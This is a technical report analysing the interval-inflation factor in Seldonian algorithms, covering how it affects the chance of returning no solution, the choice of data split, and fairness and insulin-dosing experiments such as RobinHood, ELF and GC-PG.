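Any solution that looks safe then scores higher than any that doesn't. Among solutions that look unsafe, a lower predicted bound gives a higher score. This ranking matters because Powell starts from the ordinary least-squares predictor, which may be well outside the constraint. If all unsafe solutions scored −100,000, the scores would give the optimiser no direction to move in.

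If no solution meets the widened bound, the search minimises the predicted bound. Accuracy then affects the choice only indirectly, because a predictor with smaller errors usually has a smaller s. The code still sends the result to the safety test instead of returning NSF, and that test uses the interval at its normal width. With 2,500 pairs in the safety data, the search predicts that every predictor will fail, but a predictor with a true gap of zero still passes the test about 40% of the time.

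Passing in this way does not weaken the guarantee, but it makes the factor of two a strong preference during the search, so a returned solution may not have met the widened bound.

The constant −100,000 has to be lower than the performance of any solution that looks safe. It is low enough for grades between 0 and 4, where the average squared error cannot exceed 16 if predictions stay in the same range. But a model that predicts house prices with a typical error of $1,000 has an average squared error of about a million, so its performance is about −1,000,000. The search would then rank solutions that look unsafe above it, and most runs would probably end in NSF. In the 2019 article, Thomas and colleagues use a penalty that adapts to the problem. It equals b², where b is a limit on the size of a prediction error, plus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds the tolerance.

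### Doubling each part of a constraint

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, an algorithm that learns from records of past decisions, such as which applicants received a loan. The user can write a constraint as a formula combining several rates, such as the approval rate for women divided by the approval rate for men. RobinHood computes an interval for each rate and, from these, the range of values the formula could take.

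A switch called inflateBounds is on during candidate selection and off in the safety test. When it is on, RobinHood doubles the interval for each rate, whether the interval is computed with Hoeffding's inequality or the t bound. According to the appendix, the inflation reflects the use of candidate data in place of safety data. That reason would apply even to a single solution, whereas the tutorial's reason, overfitting, applies only because the search compares many solutions.

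The switch also changes the sample size. RobinHood estimates the new size by counting the relevant records in the candidate data and multiplying by the ratio of safety data to candidate data. It can't use the total number of safety records because a rate may concern only some of them, as the approval rate for women does. In the experiments, 40% of the training data went to candidate selection and 60% to the safety test, so if the candidate data contain 400 women, the safety data should contain about 400 × 60/40 = 600.

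The pseudocode does this, multiplying by the size of the safety data and dividing by the size of the candidate data. The accompanying text inverts the ratio, which would give 267 women. Only the pseudocode's version makes sense, because the aim is to predict the interval that the safety data will produce. Following the text would make the intervals 1.5 times too wide before the doubling and three times the intended safety-test width after it.

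Doubling the interval for each rate does not always double the interval for the whole constraint. It does when, for example, the approval rate is 50% for both men and women and each interval extends 5 percentage points in both directions. The difference between the rates could then be as large as 10 points, or 20 points with doubled intervals.

If the constraint is on a ratio instead, the least favourable value is 45/55, or 0.82, with ordinary intervals and 40/60, or 0.67, with doubled ones. The distance from the measured ratio of 1 grows from 0.18 to 0.33, a factor of about 1.8. If the constraint requires a ratio of at least 0.8, a common standard in American employment law, this policy meets it with ordinary intervals but not with doubled ones. So the effective inflation factor depends on the form of the constraint as well as on the multiplier in the code.

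### What the designers think of the doubling

The UMass Amherst group calls the doubling a "hack". The second open problem listed in *Advanced Topics*, a later part of the group's tutorial, is whether a more principled way of predicting the safety test's result could replace it, perhaps one that predicts the result with high confidence. The group describes the algorithm as built from simple components and invites readers to improve on it.

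Later work keeps candidate selection and the separate safety test. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation, the search uses the number of safety records to predict the bounds, and one optimisation method adds a large penalty when a solution violates a constraint. The documentation does not specify an inflation factor for candidate selection, so users have to check the source code to find out how wide the predicted intervals are. Chittepu and colleagues also keep the separate safety test when they train language models, but they use a different form of margin.

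UMass lists how to divide the records between candidate data and safety data as the first open problem, separate from the doubling, but the two choices depend on each other. Moving from a 50/50 to a 20/80 split narrows the final interval, but it also removes the part of the doubled width that would otherwise protect against overfitting. A designer who changes the split therefore has to reconsider k.

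## How does the factor change the chance of returning no solution?

An inflation factor k that is too small can lead to No Solution Found (NSF) because the search picks a candidate that looks safe by only a narrow margin, and the safety test rejects it. A factor that is too large can also lead to NSF, since the search then finds no solution that looks safe enough. A simple model shows how quickly each risk changes with k. The model and its figures are original to this report. They use the t bound and assume samples large enough for averages to be normally distributed.

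### A candidate exactly on the limit

When accuracy conflicts with the constraint, the search tends to end with a candidate exactly on the widened limit. Its average on the candidate data is then k × t × s / √n₂ below zero, where n₂ is the number of safety records. To pass the safety test, its average on the safety data must be at least t × s / √n₂ below zero. The candidate's average on the candidate data is therefore below the test's threshold by (k − 1) × t standard errors of the safety average.

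Noise can use up this lead in two places. The candidate's true g may be higher than the candidate data suggest, and the safety average has an error of its own. Together these errors have a standard deviation of √(1 + n₂/n₁) safety standard errors. Suppose there is no selection optimism, and that all values of g near the limit were equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior). The chance of passing is then

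Φ((k − 1) × t / √(1 + n₂/n₁)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Selection optimism of b safety standard errors reduces the lead from (k − 1) × t to (k − 1) × t − b.

The table gives results for δ = 0.05 (t ≈ 1.645), with 40% of the records in the candidate data and 60% in the safety data.

| k | No optimism | Optimism of 1 standard error | Optimism of 2 standard errors |
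|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 46% | 23% |
| 2 | 85% | 66% | 41% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% | 79% |

The 50% at k = 1 means that some widening would help even if the search compared very few solutions. Optimism of one standard error is not extreme, since the search produced about that much earlier with 100 predictors whose estimates had a correlation of 0.9.

Doubling the interval helps a lot in every column. Tripling it adds only 13 percentage points when there is no optimism, but 38 when optimism is two standard errors. How far to widen the interval beyond a factor of two therefore depends on how much optimism the search produces, which the designer usually doesn't know.

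A reviewer of the RobinHood paper asked why Metevier and colleagues widen the interval during the search but not in the test. In the model, the candidate's chance of passing depends only on the difference between the two factors, so doubling the interval in the test too would lower that chance from 85% back to 50%. It would also make the test far stricter than the user requested, with an error rate of about 0.05% instead of 5%.

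The same k gives a larger lead when the user asks for more confidence, because t is larger. With k = 2 and no optimism, the chance of passing is 79% for δ = 0.1, 85% for δ = 0.05 and 93% for δ = 0.01. With the much wider Hoeffding interval in the grade example, a factor of only 1.1 gives a 92% chance of passing.

A larger k also means that fewer bad candidates reach the safety test. With optimism of one standard error, about 30% of candidates break the constraint at k = 1, compared with 3% at k = 2. The test passes at most 5% of these, so at most about 1.5% of all runs return a bad solution at k = 1, and at most about 0.15% at k = 2. Both are below the 5% that the guarantee allows.

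### How much data a wider margin needs

Call the distance by which a solution's g lies below zero its slack. To meet the widened limit, a solution needs a measured slack of at least k × t × s / √n₂. Turning this round gives the number of safety records at which a given slack is just enough:

n₂ = (k × t × s / slack)².

Because k is squared, doubling it quadruples the data needed. With s = 1 and a slack of 0.05, the search needs about 1,080 safety records at k = 1, 2,430 at k = 1.5, 4,330 at k = 2 and 9,740 at k = 3. If the safety data are 60% of the total, the designer must collect about 1,800 records for k = 1 and 7,200 for k = 2. With Hoeffding's inequality, doubling the interval in the grade example would increase the number of pairs needed from about 190,000 to about 760,000.

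For many fairness constraints, the tolerance sets the maximum slack. A gap between two groups can't be smaller than zero, so if the university tolerates a gap of 0.05 grade points, no predictor can have a slack of more than 0.05. With a tighter tolerance, the search therefore needs more data for any given k. At a tolerance of 0.025, it would need four times as much.

Other constraints offer even less room. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a Seldonian algorithm for predictions that affect people's lives later on. In the paper's experiment, a classifier predicts whether young people leaving foster care in the United States will find full-time work. It must leave both Black and White youth better off than the current classifier does, on a synthetic measure of later well-being. Weber and colleagues could set how strongly the predictions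 influence that measure.

When predictions had strong influence, ELF returned no classifier in runs with fewer than 1,000 training records and returned one in 91% of runs with 4,096. It returned solutions less often as the influence approached zero, which follows from the formula above. If predictions have a tenth of the influence, the best possible improvement is a tenth as large, and finding it takes a hundred times as much data at the same spread, whatever the value of k. At zero influence no classifier can improve on the current one, so NSF is the right answer.

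ELF's classifiers were also less accurate when data were scarce. With 1,000 records their accuracy was 83%, while competing methods exceeded 90% but broke the constraints. The difference narrowed as the data grew, as would be expected if the search needs a margin that shrinks with sample size. However, the experiment varied the amount of data and the influence, not k, so it can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the widening.

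### Failing the test, or never meeting the limit

Lowering one risk raises the other, so it helps to calculate them together. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, split 40/60, with s = 1 and δ = 0.05. The search can choose from a continuous range of solutions. The most accurate ones break the constraint, and each increase in slack, up to a maximum of 0.05, reduces accuracy. All the solutions share the same sampling error, so there is no selection optimism.

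If no solution meets the widened limit, an algorithm that treats the limit as strict returns NSF at once. A less strict design can instead choose the solution with the lowest predicted bound and send it to the safety test, as in the UMass Amherst tutorial.

| k | Some solution meets the widened limit | Algorithm returns a solution, strict limit | Algorithm returns a solution, with fallback | Average true slack of the candidate, with fallback |
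|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 47% | 50% | 0.021 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 57% | 70% | 0.031 |
| 2 | 68% | 54% | 85% | 0.039 |
| 3 | 19% | 18% | 97% | 0.048 |

With a strict limit, the return rate peaks at about 58%, when k is between 1.6 and 1.7, and then falls. Nearly all refusals come from the safety test at k = 1 and from the search at k = 3, where the search rejects solutions that would have passed the test. No value of k gives a good return rate here, because there is too little data for a slack of 0.05.

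With the fallback, the return rate keeps rising as k increases. When the search can't meet the widened limit, it chooses the solution with the most slack, which passes the safety test about 99% of the time. But the fallback reduces accuracy. At k = 3, the search falls back in 81% of runs and returns the safest and least accurate solution in the range, even though many of the more accurate ones would probably have passed. So a designer who watches only the NSF rate could keep increasing k without noticing how much performance drops.

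A very large k can cause NSF even with the fallback. The predicted bound is the average plus k times the width, so when k is large enough, the ranking depends mostly on the width. Suppose the safety data contain 2,500 records and the search has two solutions left. P has g = −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, while Q has g = 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. P has an 80% chance of passing the safety test and Q has a 5% chance. If the candidate data measure both correctly, P has the lower predicted bound for any k below about 3. For larger k, Q has the lower bound because its estimates vary less, so the fallback sends Q to the test.

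A user who receives NSF needs to know which of the two problems caused it, since one calls for a larger k and the other for a smaller k or more data. UMass lists the lack of any explanation for NSF as an open problem, but the widened bound computed for the candidate gives part of the answer. If that bound was zero or less, the search wrongly predicted a pass, so the margin was probably too small. If it was above zero, the search found no solution that met the limit. A designer can record this bound without using the safety data, but changing k and rerunning the test on the same data would break the guarantee.

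Experiments on fair representation learning, in which one organisation turns raw records into numerical summaries that others use for their own predictions, provide some evidence of the first problem. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to limit the gap between groups in any prediction made from those summaries. Supplying the search with labels for a prediction task helped only slightly. They suspect that a more predictive summary also reveals more about group membership. With a strict tolerance on one dataset, the search sometimes chose the better-performing summary, which then failed the fairness test, so the result was NSF. In the model, the same conflict between accuracy and the constraint puts a candidate on the limit.

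### A factor that has to multiply the right thing

*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) describes nearly the same candidate selection and doubles the interval's width. Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed factor with a setting, α, of at least 1. They used separate validation data to choose settings, looking first for those that satisfied the constraint and then for those that rarely led to NSF. Across the three datasets, the algorithm returned a solution in at least 90% of runs.

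Tuning the factor makes sense, since the best value depends on the data and the search. But Luo and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the whole upper bound U by α, not just the width. The search then requires α × U ≤ 0, which for any positive α is the same as requiring U ≤ 0, so α doesn't create a margin. It can still change how strongly the search reacts to the constraint, because their optimiser adds the scaled bound to its objective.

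A factor applied before subtracting the tolerance would move the limit differently. If the upper bound on the gap is B and the tolerance is ε, requiring α × B ≤ ε is the same as lowering the tolerance to ε/α. With α = 2 and a tolerance of 0.08, B would have to be at most 0.04, however much data the search had.

The high return rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a widened interval works. A candidate exactly on an unwidened limit would pass only half the time. Either the program computes the margin differently from the printed formula, or its candidates usually had slack.

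### The data split is a second setting

*Safety Test*, the part of UMass' tutorial that implements the final check, puts 40% of the records into the candidate data and calls the choice arbitrary. Thomas and colleagues instead used 20% for grade prediction, while Luo and colleagues used 90% of their training records for the search.

The split affects both how wide the final interval is and how much protection a given k provides, and the model can be used to weigh these effects against each other.

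For a chosen probability of passing, the total slack a candidate on the limit must show is

s × (t / √n₂ + c / √n₁ + z × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The first term is the width of the interval in the safety test. The second covers selection optimism equal to c candidate standard errors. The third covers noise, where z = 1.28 gives a 90% chance of passing. Dividing the sum by t × s / √n₂ gives the factor k that produces this margin.

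The table uses 10,000 records, s = 1 and δ = 0.05. It sets c to 0.82, which equals one safety standard error with a 40/60 split.

| Candidate / safety data | Chance of passing at k = 2 | k for a 90% chance of passing | Slack that this k requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 50% | 3.7 | 0.069 |
| 40% / 60% | 66% | 2.8 | 0.060 |
| 50% / 50% | 72% | 2.6 | 0.060 |
| 80% / 20% | 87% | 2.1 | 0.078 |
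| 90% / 10% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.103 |

The same factor of 2 gives a 50% chance of passing with one split and 90% with another. This doesn't make the 90/10 split the best choice, because its small safety set makes the interval very wide, and few solutions may have a slack of 0.103. Between 40% and 50% candidate data, the required slack stays close to its minimum. The tutorial's arbitrary 40% is therefore a reasonable default, at least with this amount of optimism, but it needs a k closer to 3 than to 2.

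Designers may have good reasons to choose another split. A large neural network may need most of the records to learn the main task at all, which this analysis does not account for. Giving it those records allows a smaller k but widens the interval in the test. With a very simple model and a strict tolerance, a larger safety set may be worthwhile, provided that k rises with it.

Software can also choose the split automatically. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* documents a routine that resamples the candidate data to create many artificial datasets. For each possible split, it runs the algorithm on these datasets and estimates how often a solution passes. It can tune other settings for the same purpose. If a designer included k among them, the routine would tend to increase it when the search has a fallback, because the target is the probability of passing,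 not accuracy. The routine would need a target that includes both.

*CSPI-MT* (2024) describes a method for setting a cutoff, such as the score above which a person receives a treatment. The method takes the data split as an input and uses the estimated chance of passing the safety test in its search for a cutoff. In one example, the cutoff with the highest estimated improvement failed the test, but starting from the cutoff with the highest estimated chance of passing led to at least one that passed.

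Dividing the candidate data once more can reduce selection optimism directly. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this for systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough. It uses one part of the planning data to produce eight candidate plans for dividing cases into groups, and another to choose among them. The second part gives a less biased comparison because it played no role in constructing the plans. But both steps have fewer records, so the extra split helps only if the reduction in bias outweighs the added noise. In the formula above, the extra split lowers both c and the number of records behind each estimate.

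### Why a fixed factor matters less as the data grow

Under RobinHood's consistency theorem, if some solution satisfies the constraint with a little slack, the probability that RobinHood returns a solution that satisfies the constraint approaches 1 as the number of records grows. The theorem also assumes that the estimates converge to the true values and that small changes to a solution usually have small effects.

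The "little slack" is a small positive constant, ξ (xi). The search requires the widened bound to be at or below −ξ instead of zero, so at least one solution must have a slack greater than ξ. The proof then has three steps:

- The interval width shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and so does twice the width. With enough data, the widened bound for every solution is therefore close to its true g.
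- Since the search demands a bound of −ξ or less, the chosen candidate will eventually have a true slack of at least ξ/2.
- The interval in the safety test eventually becomes narrower than this slack, so the candidate passes.

The argument works equally for a factor of 1, 2 or 10, because a width that shrinks to zero still does so when multiplied by any fixed number. Weber and colleagues adapt the proof for ELF.

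The assumption that a fair solution exists is quite mild for many fairness constraints, although one reviewer of Metevier and colleagues' paper called it very strong. Another reviewer pointed out that a policy that decides at random treats groups equally, so it satisfies a constraint such as equal opportunity. That policy's slack is the whole tolerance, and the theorem only needs ξ to be smaller than that. The assumption is stronger when a solution has to improve on the current one for every group, as in the foster care experiment, because such a solution may not exist.

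The constant ξ matters more than its size suggests. In the model of a candidate on the limit, the chance of passing depends on the ratio n₂/n₁ but not on the total amount of data, because more data narrow the interval but also move the candidate closer to zero by the same proportion. With k = 2, a 40/60 split and no optimism, the algorithm would return NSF in 15% of runs even with a billion records.

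Adding ξ changes the chance of passing to

Φ(((k − 1) × t + ξ × √n₂ / s) / √(1 + n₂/n₁)).

The new term grows with the data and eventually becomes much larger than the contribution from k. The figures below use ξ = 0.01, s = 1 and the same split.

| Safety records | Chance of passing at k = 1 | Chance of passing at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 99.9% |

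The search in the UMass tutorial has no such constant. The UMass list of open problems also includes whether this algorithm is consistent. According to the list, the designers built the other algorithm specifically to make a proof possible. In the model, a fixed fraction of candidates keeps failing when accuracy and the constraint conflict, which suggests that the tutorial's algorithm is not consistent in that case. The problem disappears if the most accurate solution already satisfies the constraint with slack, because nothing then drives the search to stop at the limit.

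A fixed ξ also has a drawback, since it keeps the search away from the limit even when the data would justify going closer. With a tolerance of 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, the search never accepts a measured gap above 0.04. Letting k increase very slowly with the sample size would avoid this, because the margin would still shrink to zero while the chance of passing approached 1.

### When to use a small, medium or large factor

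*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* makes returning NSF less often part of the design goal. How far to pursue this depends on how much harm an NSF does. If the university already has a decent admissions process, an occasional NSF may do less harm than a predictor that is less accurate in every run.

Before choosing k, a designer can work out the largest factor that the safest solution could meet on average:

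slack × √n₂ / (t × s).

In the grade example, with a maximum slack of 0.05 and t = 1.96, this value is 1.3 for 2,500 pairs of safety records, 2.6 for 10,000 and 5.1 for 40,000. With a factor above it, a strict search will mostly return NSF, and a search with a fallback will mostly return its safest solution.

A small factor, from 1 to about 1.5, is best when improving accuracy also helps satisfy the constraint, because the search then rarely ends on the limit. It also suits Hoeffding's inequality, which already gives wide intervals. When data are scarce and the limit is strict, larger factors may rule out every solution, but with a small factor the safety test will reject many candidates.

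A factor between 2 and 3 is a better starting point for the t bound when accuracy conflicts with the constraint and the data split is fairly even. A factor of 2 is enough for an 85% chance of passing if there is almost no selection optimism. With moderate selection optimism, a 90% chance requires a factor closer to 2.8.

Factors above 3 make sense when the candidate data are a small share of the total or when the search compares many widely differing solutions, provided there is enough data that the extra slack reduces accuracy only a little. For example, with 20% candidate data and moderate optimism, the model gives a factor of 3.7. If the maximum slack is 0.05, the safest solution needs at least about 19,000 records in total to meet that limit on average. With fewer records, it is better to change the split than to keep widening the interval.

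## What do the experiments on fairness and diabetes treatment show?

All these recommendations come from a model. Checking them would require running the same Seldonian algorithm on the same data with several values of k. The experiments on fairness and insulin dosing instead each run a complete algorithm with one fixed rule for the interval width and compare it with methods that have no safety test. These experiments do show how much data the algorithms need and how often they return a bad solution, and one is simple enough for us to work out the downside of doubling the interval.

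### Predicting grades

For the regression results described earlier, Thomas and colleagues trained each method on all but one student, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for each of the 43,303 students. The Seldonian algorithm returned a predictor every time. The gap between men's and women's average errors was 0.03, within the tolerance of 0.05, and the squared error was slightly higher than with ordinary regression.

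Any two of these training sets share all but one of their students, so the many successes are little more evidence than one success on a single dataset. One success is consistent with the model, in which a doubled interval with a 20/80 split leads to NSF for about a fifth of datasets.

Thomas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the training sets really differed. The task was to predict whether a student's average grade would reach 3.0. They imposed one of five definitions of fairness at a time, each with δ = 0.05:

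- **Disparate impact:** the classifier must predict success for one group at least 80% as often as for the other.
- **Demographic parity:** the rates of predicted success may differ by at most 0.15.
- **Equal opportunity:** among students who do reach 3.0, the rates of wrong predictions may differ by at most 0.2.
- **Predictive equality:** among students who don't reach 3.0, the rates of wrong predictions may differ by at most 0.2.
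- **Equalised odds:** the last two differences may add up to at most 0.35.

The experiments included 250 trials for each training-set size. Each trial used a random training set and a larger sample of the remaining records to check whether the classifier was fair. The Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition of fairness and every training-set size. Standard classifiers typically broke it at all sizes. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods that limit unfairness but have no safety test, often returned unfair classifiers when the training set was small, even for the definitions they were built to enforce.

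With little data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned No Solution Found (NSF), and some of their classifiers were less accurate. Their low violation rates on small training sets are less impressive than they look, because an algorithm that mostly returns NSF has few chances to break a constraint. Given enough data, the algorithms consistently returned solutions with accuracy close to that of the best alternatives. Thomas and colleagues describe the amount needed only as reasonable.

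The Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial *Predicting student GPAs from application materials with fairness guarantees* repeated this study with 50 trials for each dataset size. The Seldonian algorithm needed more data than the methods it was compared with, but it was the only one that satisfied the constraints at every size. A newer version of Fairlearn reached nearly the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it violated the disparate impact constraint with high probability at most sizes.

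The repetition needed slightly less data than the original. The developers think this is probably because they searched by gradient descent, while Thomas and colleagues used an optimiser that doesn't use gradients. For demographic parity, another possible reason is that the tutorial sets the tolerance at 0.2 instead of 0.15. The amount of data needed for a given k is inversely proportional to the square of the slack, so for any given classifier this change alone would reduce the data needed by at least 44%. The two programs may also widen the interval by different amounts.

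### How much accuracy does doubling cost?

In the house-price example by Hoag and colleagues, the algorithm predicts prices from house size and must be similarly accurate in two zip codes. On these synthetic data, it returned no solutions until it had about 1,000 records. Its solutions never broke the constraint, but they had a higher squared error than those of ordinary linear regression, which always broke it.

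Some of that extra error is the price of the constraint itself. Some comes from the uncertainty that the safety test has to allow for, and only the rest comes from widening the interval during the search. A plot of total error can't separate these costs, but the synthetic job applicants of Thomas and colleagues make it possible to calculate them. In that example, aptitude follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The quality of a résumé equals aptitude plus noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. If a predictor multiplies résumé quality by a slope w between 0 and 1, then

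gap between the groups = 2 × (1 − w),

mean squared error = 2 × (1 − w)² + w².

The error is smallest when w is 2/3, but the gap is then 0.67, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. The last two rows of the table were calculated, not measured, assuming 10,000 applicants, a 20/80 split and a search that ends exactly on its limit.

| Search | Gap of the chosen predictor | Mean squared error | Chance of passing the safety test |
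|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| Constraint, unlimited data | 0.10 | 0.91 | – |
| Constraint, k = 1 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Constraint, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 73% |

The constraint alone accounts for three quarters of the total increase in error. Doubling the interval adds about 0.04 to the error and raises the chance of passing by 24 percentage points. With a million applicants, doubling would add only about 0.004. At least in this example, one can infer very little about k from the accuracy that a Seldonian algorithm loses, because most of the loss would occur at any k.

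It is less clear which factor the experiment used. In the published pseudocode, the search predicts the interval width from the number of safety records, but the safety test pairs people from the two groups, so it has at most half as many differences as records. With equal groups, the "doubled" interval is therefore only 1.41 times as wide as the test's interval, and the chance of passing falls from 73% to 62%. Thomas and colleagues found that the algorithm returned a predictor more than half the time once it had around 10,000 applicants, which is consistent with either figure.

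The same mismatch would be more serious for the version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, because its printed formula doesn't widen the interval. The search would predict an interval 0.71 times as wide as the real one, and a candidate on the limit would fail more often than it passed, however much data there was. Yet this version returned a predictor in most runs once it had about 300,000 applicants. Either the program differs from the pseudocode, or its search usually stopped before reaching the limit.

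### Insulin dosing

The diabetes experiment does not use a widened confidence interval. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a formula with two personal settings determines the dose. One setting controls how much insulin to take for the carbohydrates in the meal, and the other controls how strongly to correct the current blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials of such treatments.

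A physician first proposes a range for each setting. The algorithm receives records of days on which the simulated patient used settings drawn at random from these ranges. It then chooses among 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. Its choice must not worsen low blood sugar, a constraint that gives severe episodes more weight.

This algorithm tests every option on all the data and divides δ among the tests. With 27 options and one bound for the current treatment, each interval is about 1.8 times as wide as for a single test. The proof requires this near-doubling, so it is not an added safety margin against overfitting.

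In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm first returned new settings after about a month of data and always did so after about 180 days. It never chose settings that increased low blood sugar. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often chose such settings when it had little data, although its objective also penalised low blood sugar. The comparison algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe, and by then the Seldonian algorithm was returning new settings frequently, so requiring the guarantee caused little delay.

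Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other constraints and with ten simulated patients, using 32 trials each. Violations stayed well below 5%. When the constraint counted only the time spent below a threshold, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most readings then carry no information about the harm. Another version ruled out new settings that increased the time spent with high blood sugar. For the main simulated patient, none of the 27 options could improve the objective without breaking this constraint, so no choice of k would have helped, and the algorithm returned NSF in every trial.

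A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, replaces the list of 27 options with a search over continuous ranges. At first the search could choose ranges of any size, and it overfitted by shrinking them until they contained only a few days of data. A penalty on small ranges didn't fully solve this, so its developers fixed the size and let the search choose only the centre.

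Widening the interval may not have solved the problem either. Over a few days, both the average and the spread of the results can be favourable by luck, and an interval that is far too narrow can still be too narrow after its width is doubled. Limiting what the search could choose removed the cause of the problem.

### RobinHood and a recent criticism

RobinHood doubles its confidence intervals during the search. Metevier and colleagues tested it on a tutoring system, for which they ran a user study, on loan approval, using a German credit dataset, and on criminal recidivism, using data from the news organisation ProPublica. RobinHood produced fair policies in each case, and the researchers describe its performance as competitive with other algorithms of its kind.

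One reviewer of Metevier and colleagues' paper noticed that the failure rates of the competing methods approached RobinHood's as the training data grew. Sampling error shrinks with more data, so any method whose solutions satisfy the constraint with some slack should show this pattern. The safety test therefore matters most when data are scarce. Another reviewer suggested a simpler comparison, with a method that includes the constraint as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically during training.

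Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) present such a method, GC-PG, in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* and compare it with RobinHood. They argue that RobinHood is hard to apply to large problems, and that requiring a high-probability guarantee can make it too conservative. Their constraint limits the difference in average reward between two groups. They averaged the results over 30 runs for each of three ways of generating the past decisions, and the table gives the range across the three.

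| Data (number of records) | Groups and tolerance | Reward without constraint | RobinHood | GC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use (1,876) | Education, 0.03 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Drug use (1,876) | Gender, 0.03 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Student grades (2,392) | Parents' education, 0.07 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Income (48,759) | Gender, 0.07 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.78–0.80 |
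| Income (48,759) | Race, 0.05 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.80–0.82 |

On the drug data, RobinHood did worse than chance. There are four actions, so choosing at random gives a reward of about 0.25, and the random policy in these data had a gap between groups of 0.02 or less. According to Guo and colleagues, when no policy meets its limit, the search minimises the upper bound on the gap and ignores the reward. This probably explains the result, because a policy that seldom succeeds for anyone has a small gap and a small spread, and therefore a low upper bound.

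This doesn't show that doubling was the mistake. Guo and colleagues trained on 70% of the records. If 60% of those go to the safety data, as in the original RobinHood experiments, the safety data has about 400 people per group. At δ = 0.05 and k = 1, the interval for the random policy's gap is then at least 0.05 wide, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.03. The search would therefore have had to fall back on minimising the bound with any factor of 1 or more, and a working safety test would then usually have returned NSF.

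The test appears not to have worked as intended in this comparison. Guo and colleagues report a reward for RobinHood in every setting but don't report how often it returned NSF. In one of the income experiments, RobinHood's gap averaged 0.095 with a standard deviation of 0.011, above the tolerance of 0.07. Nearly all of those runs must have exceeded the tolerance, though a test with δ = 0.05 should allow this in at most 5% of runs. RobinHood's average gap exceeded the tolerance in 5 of the 15 settings, compared with 6 for GC-PG, which offers no such guarantee.

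The objection about large problems is more convincing. RobinHood searches with CMA-ES, an optimiser that tracks how every pair of weights should vary together. Guo and colleagues' largest dataset has 1,578 features and 12 possible actions, so even a linear policy would have almost 19,000 weights, or about 180 million pairs. But the guarantee doesn't depend on the optimiser, and the Seldonian Toolkit developers already used gradient descent instead of CMA-ES when they repeated the grade study.

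### Why low violation rates say little about the factor

The safety test limits the violation rate for any k, so algorithms with k = 1 and k = 10 should both pass an experiment that checks this rate. The insulin algorithm did not widen its interval, and its violation rate was as low as those of the algorithms that widened theirs. Methods without a safety test often violated constraints. The low rates are therefore evidence that the test works and that its statistical assumptions were good enough for these data.

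A larger k should still lower the violation rate somewhat. But the model's upper limits of about 1.5% for k = 1 and 0.15% for k = 2 imply at most about four violations in 250 trials for k = 1 and fewer than one for k = 2. That difference is too small to measure reliably. Some of the experiments have too few trials even to confirm the 5% limit, as the next table shows for an algorithm with no violations.

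| Trials without a violation | Highest true violation rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

We can learn more about k from how often the algorithms return a solution. In the repetition of the grade study, this rate reached 100% with enough data. Under the model, it would be only 85% for a candidate on the limit with k = 2 and a 40/60 split. The standard classifiers were mostly unfair, so accuracy did conflict with the constraints, and we would expect candidates near the limit.

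The way the algorithm combines intervals could explain much of the difference. It bounds each group's rate separately and adds the two widths, although two independent errors are rarely both at their worst. The combined interval is therefore wider than a single interval for the gap between the rates, and doubling it adds a larger margin. When the two rates are equally precise, the chance of passing at k = 2 rises to between 96% and 98%. If this explanation is right, a factor that works well for these fairness definitions may be too small for a constraint with a single interval.

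### An experiment that would test the factor

Repeating the grade study with k set to 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 would directly measure how k affects the share of candidates that pass the safety test. Anyone could do this, because Thomas and colleagues published their data and code. Using the same training sets and splits for every value of k would ensure that luck in the data affects all of them equally. With 250 trials, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points or less, so differences as large as those in the model would be easy to see.

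Besides the return rate, the experimenter should record whether each run's candidate met the widened limit, to distinguish the two causes of NSF. The accuracy of rejected candidates should also be recorded, because an average over returned solutions leaves out the datasets on which the search failed, and these may differ from one k to another. Repeating the experiment with 20/80 and 50/50 splits would show whether the best factor depends on the split as strongly as the model predicts.

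Thomas and colleagues (2019) left open whether the algorithm is consistent when the interval is doubled. Experiments with larger training sets would help answer this. If the pass rate at k = 2 levelled off below 100% as the training set grew, the algorithm would not be consistent for the problem being tested.

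## Does a wider margin help when training language models?

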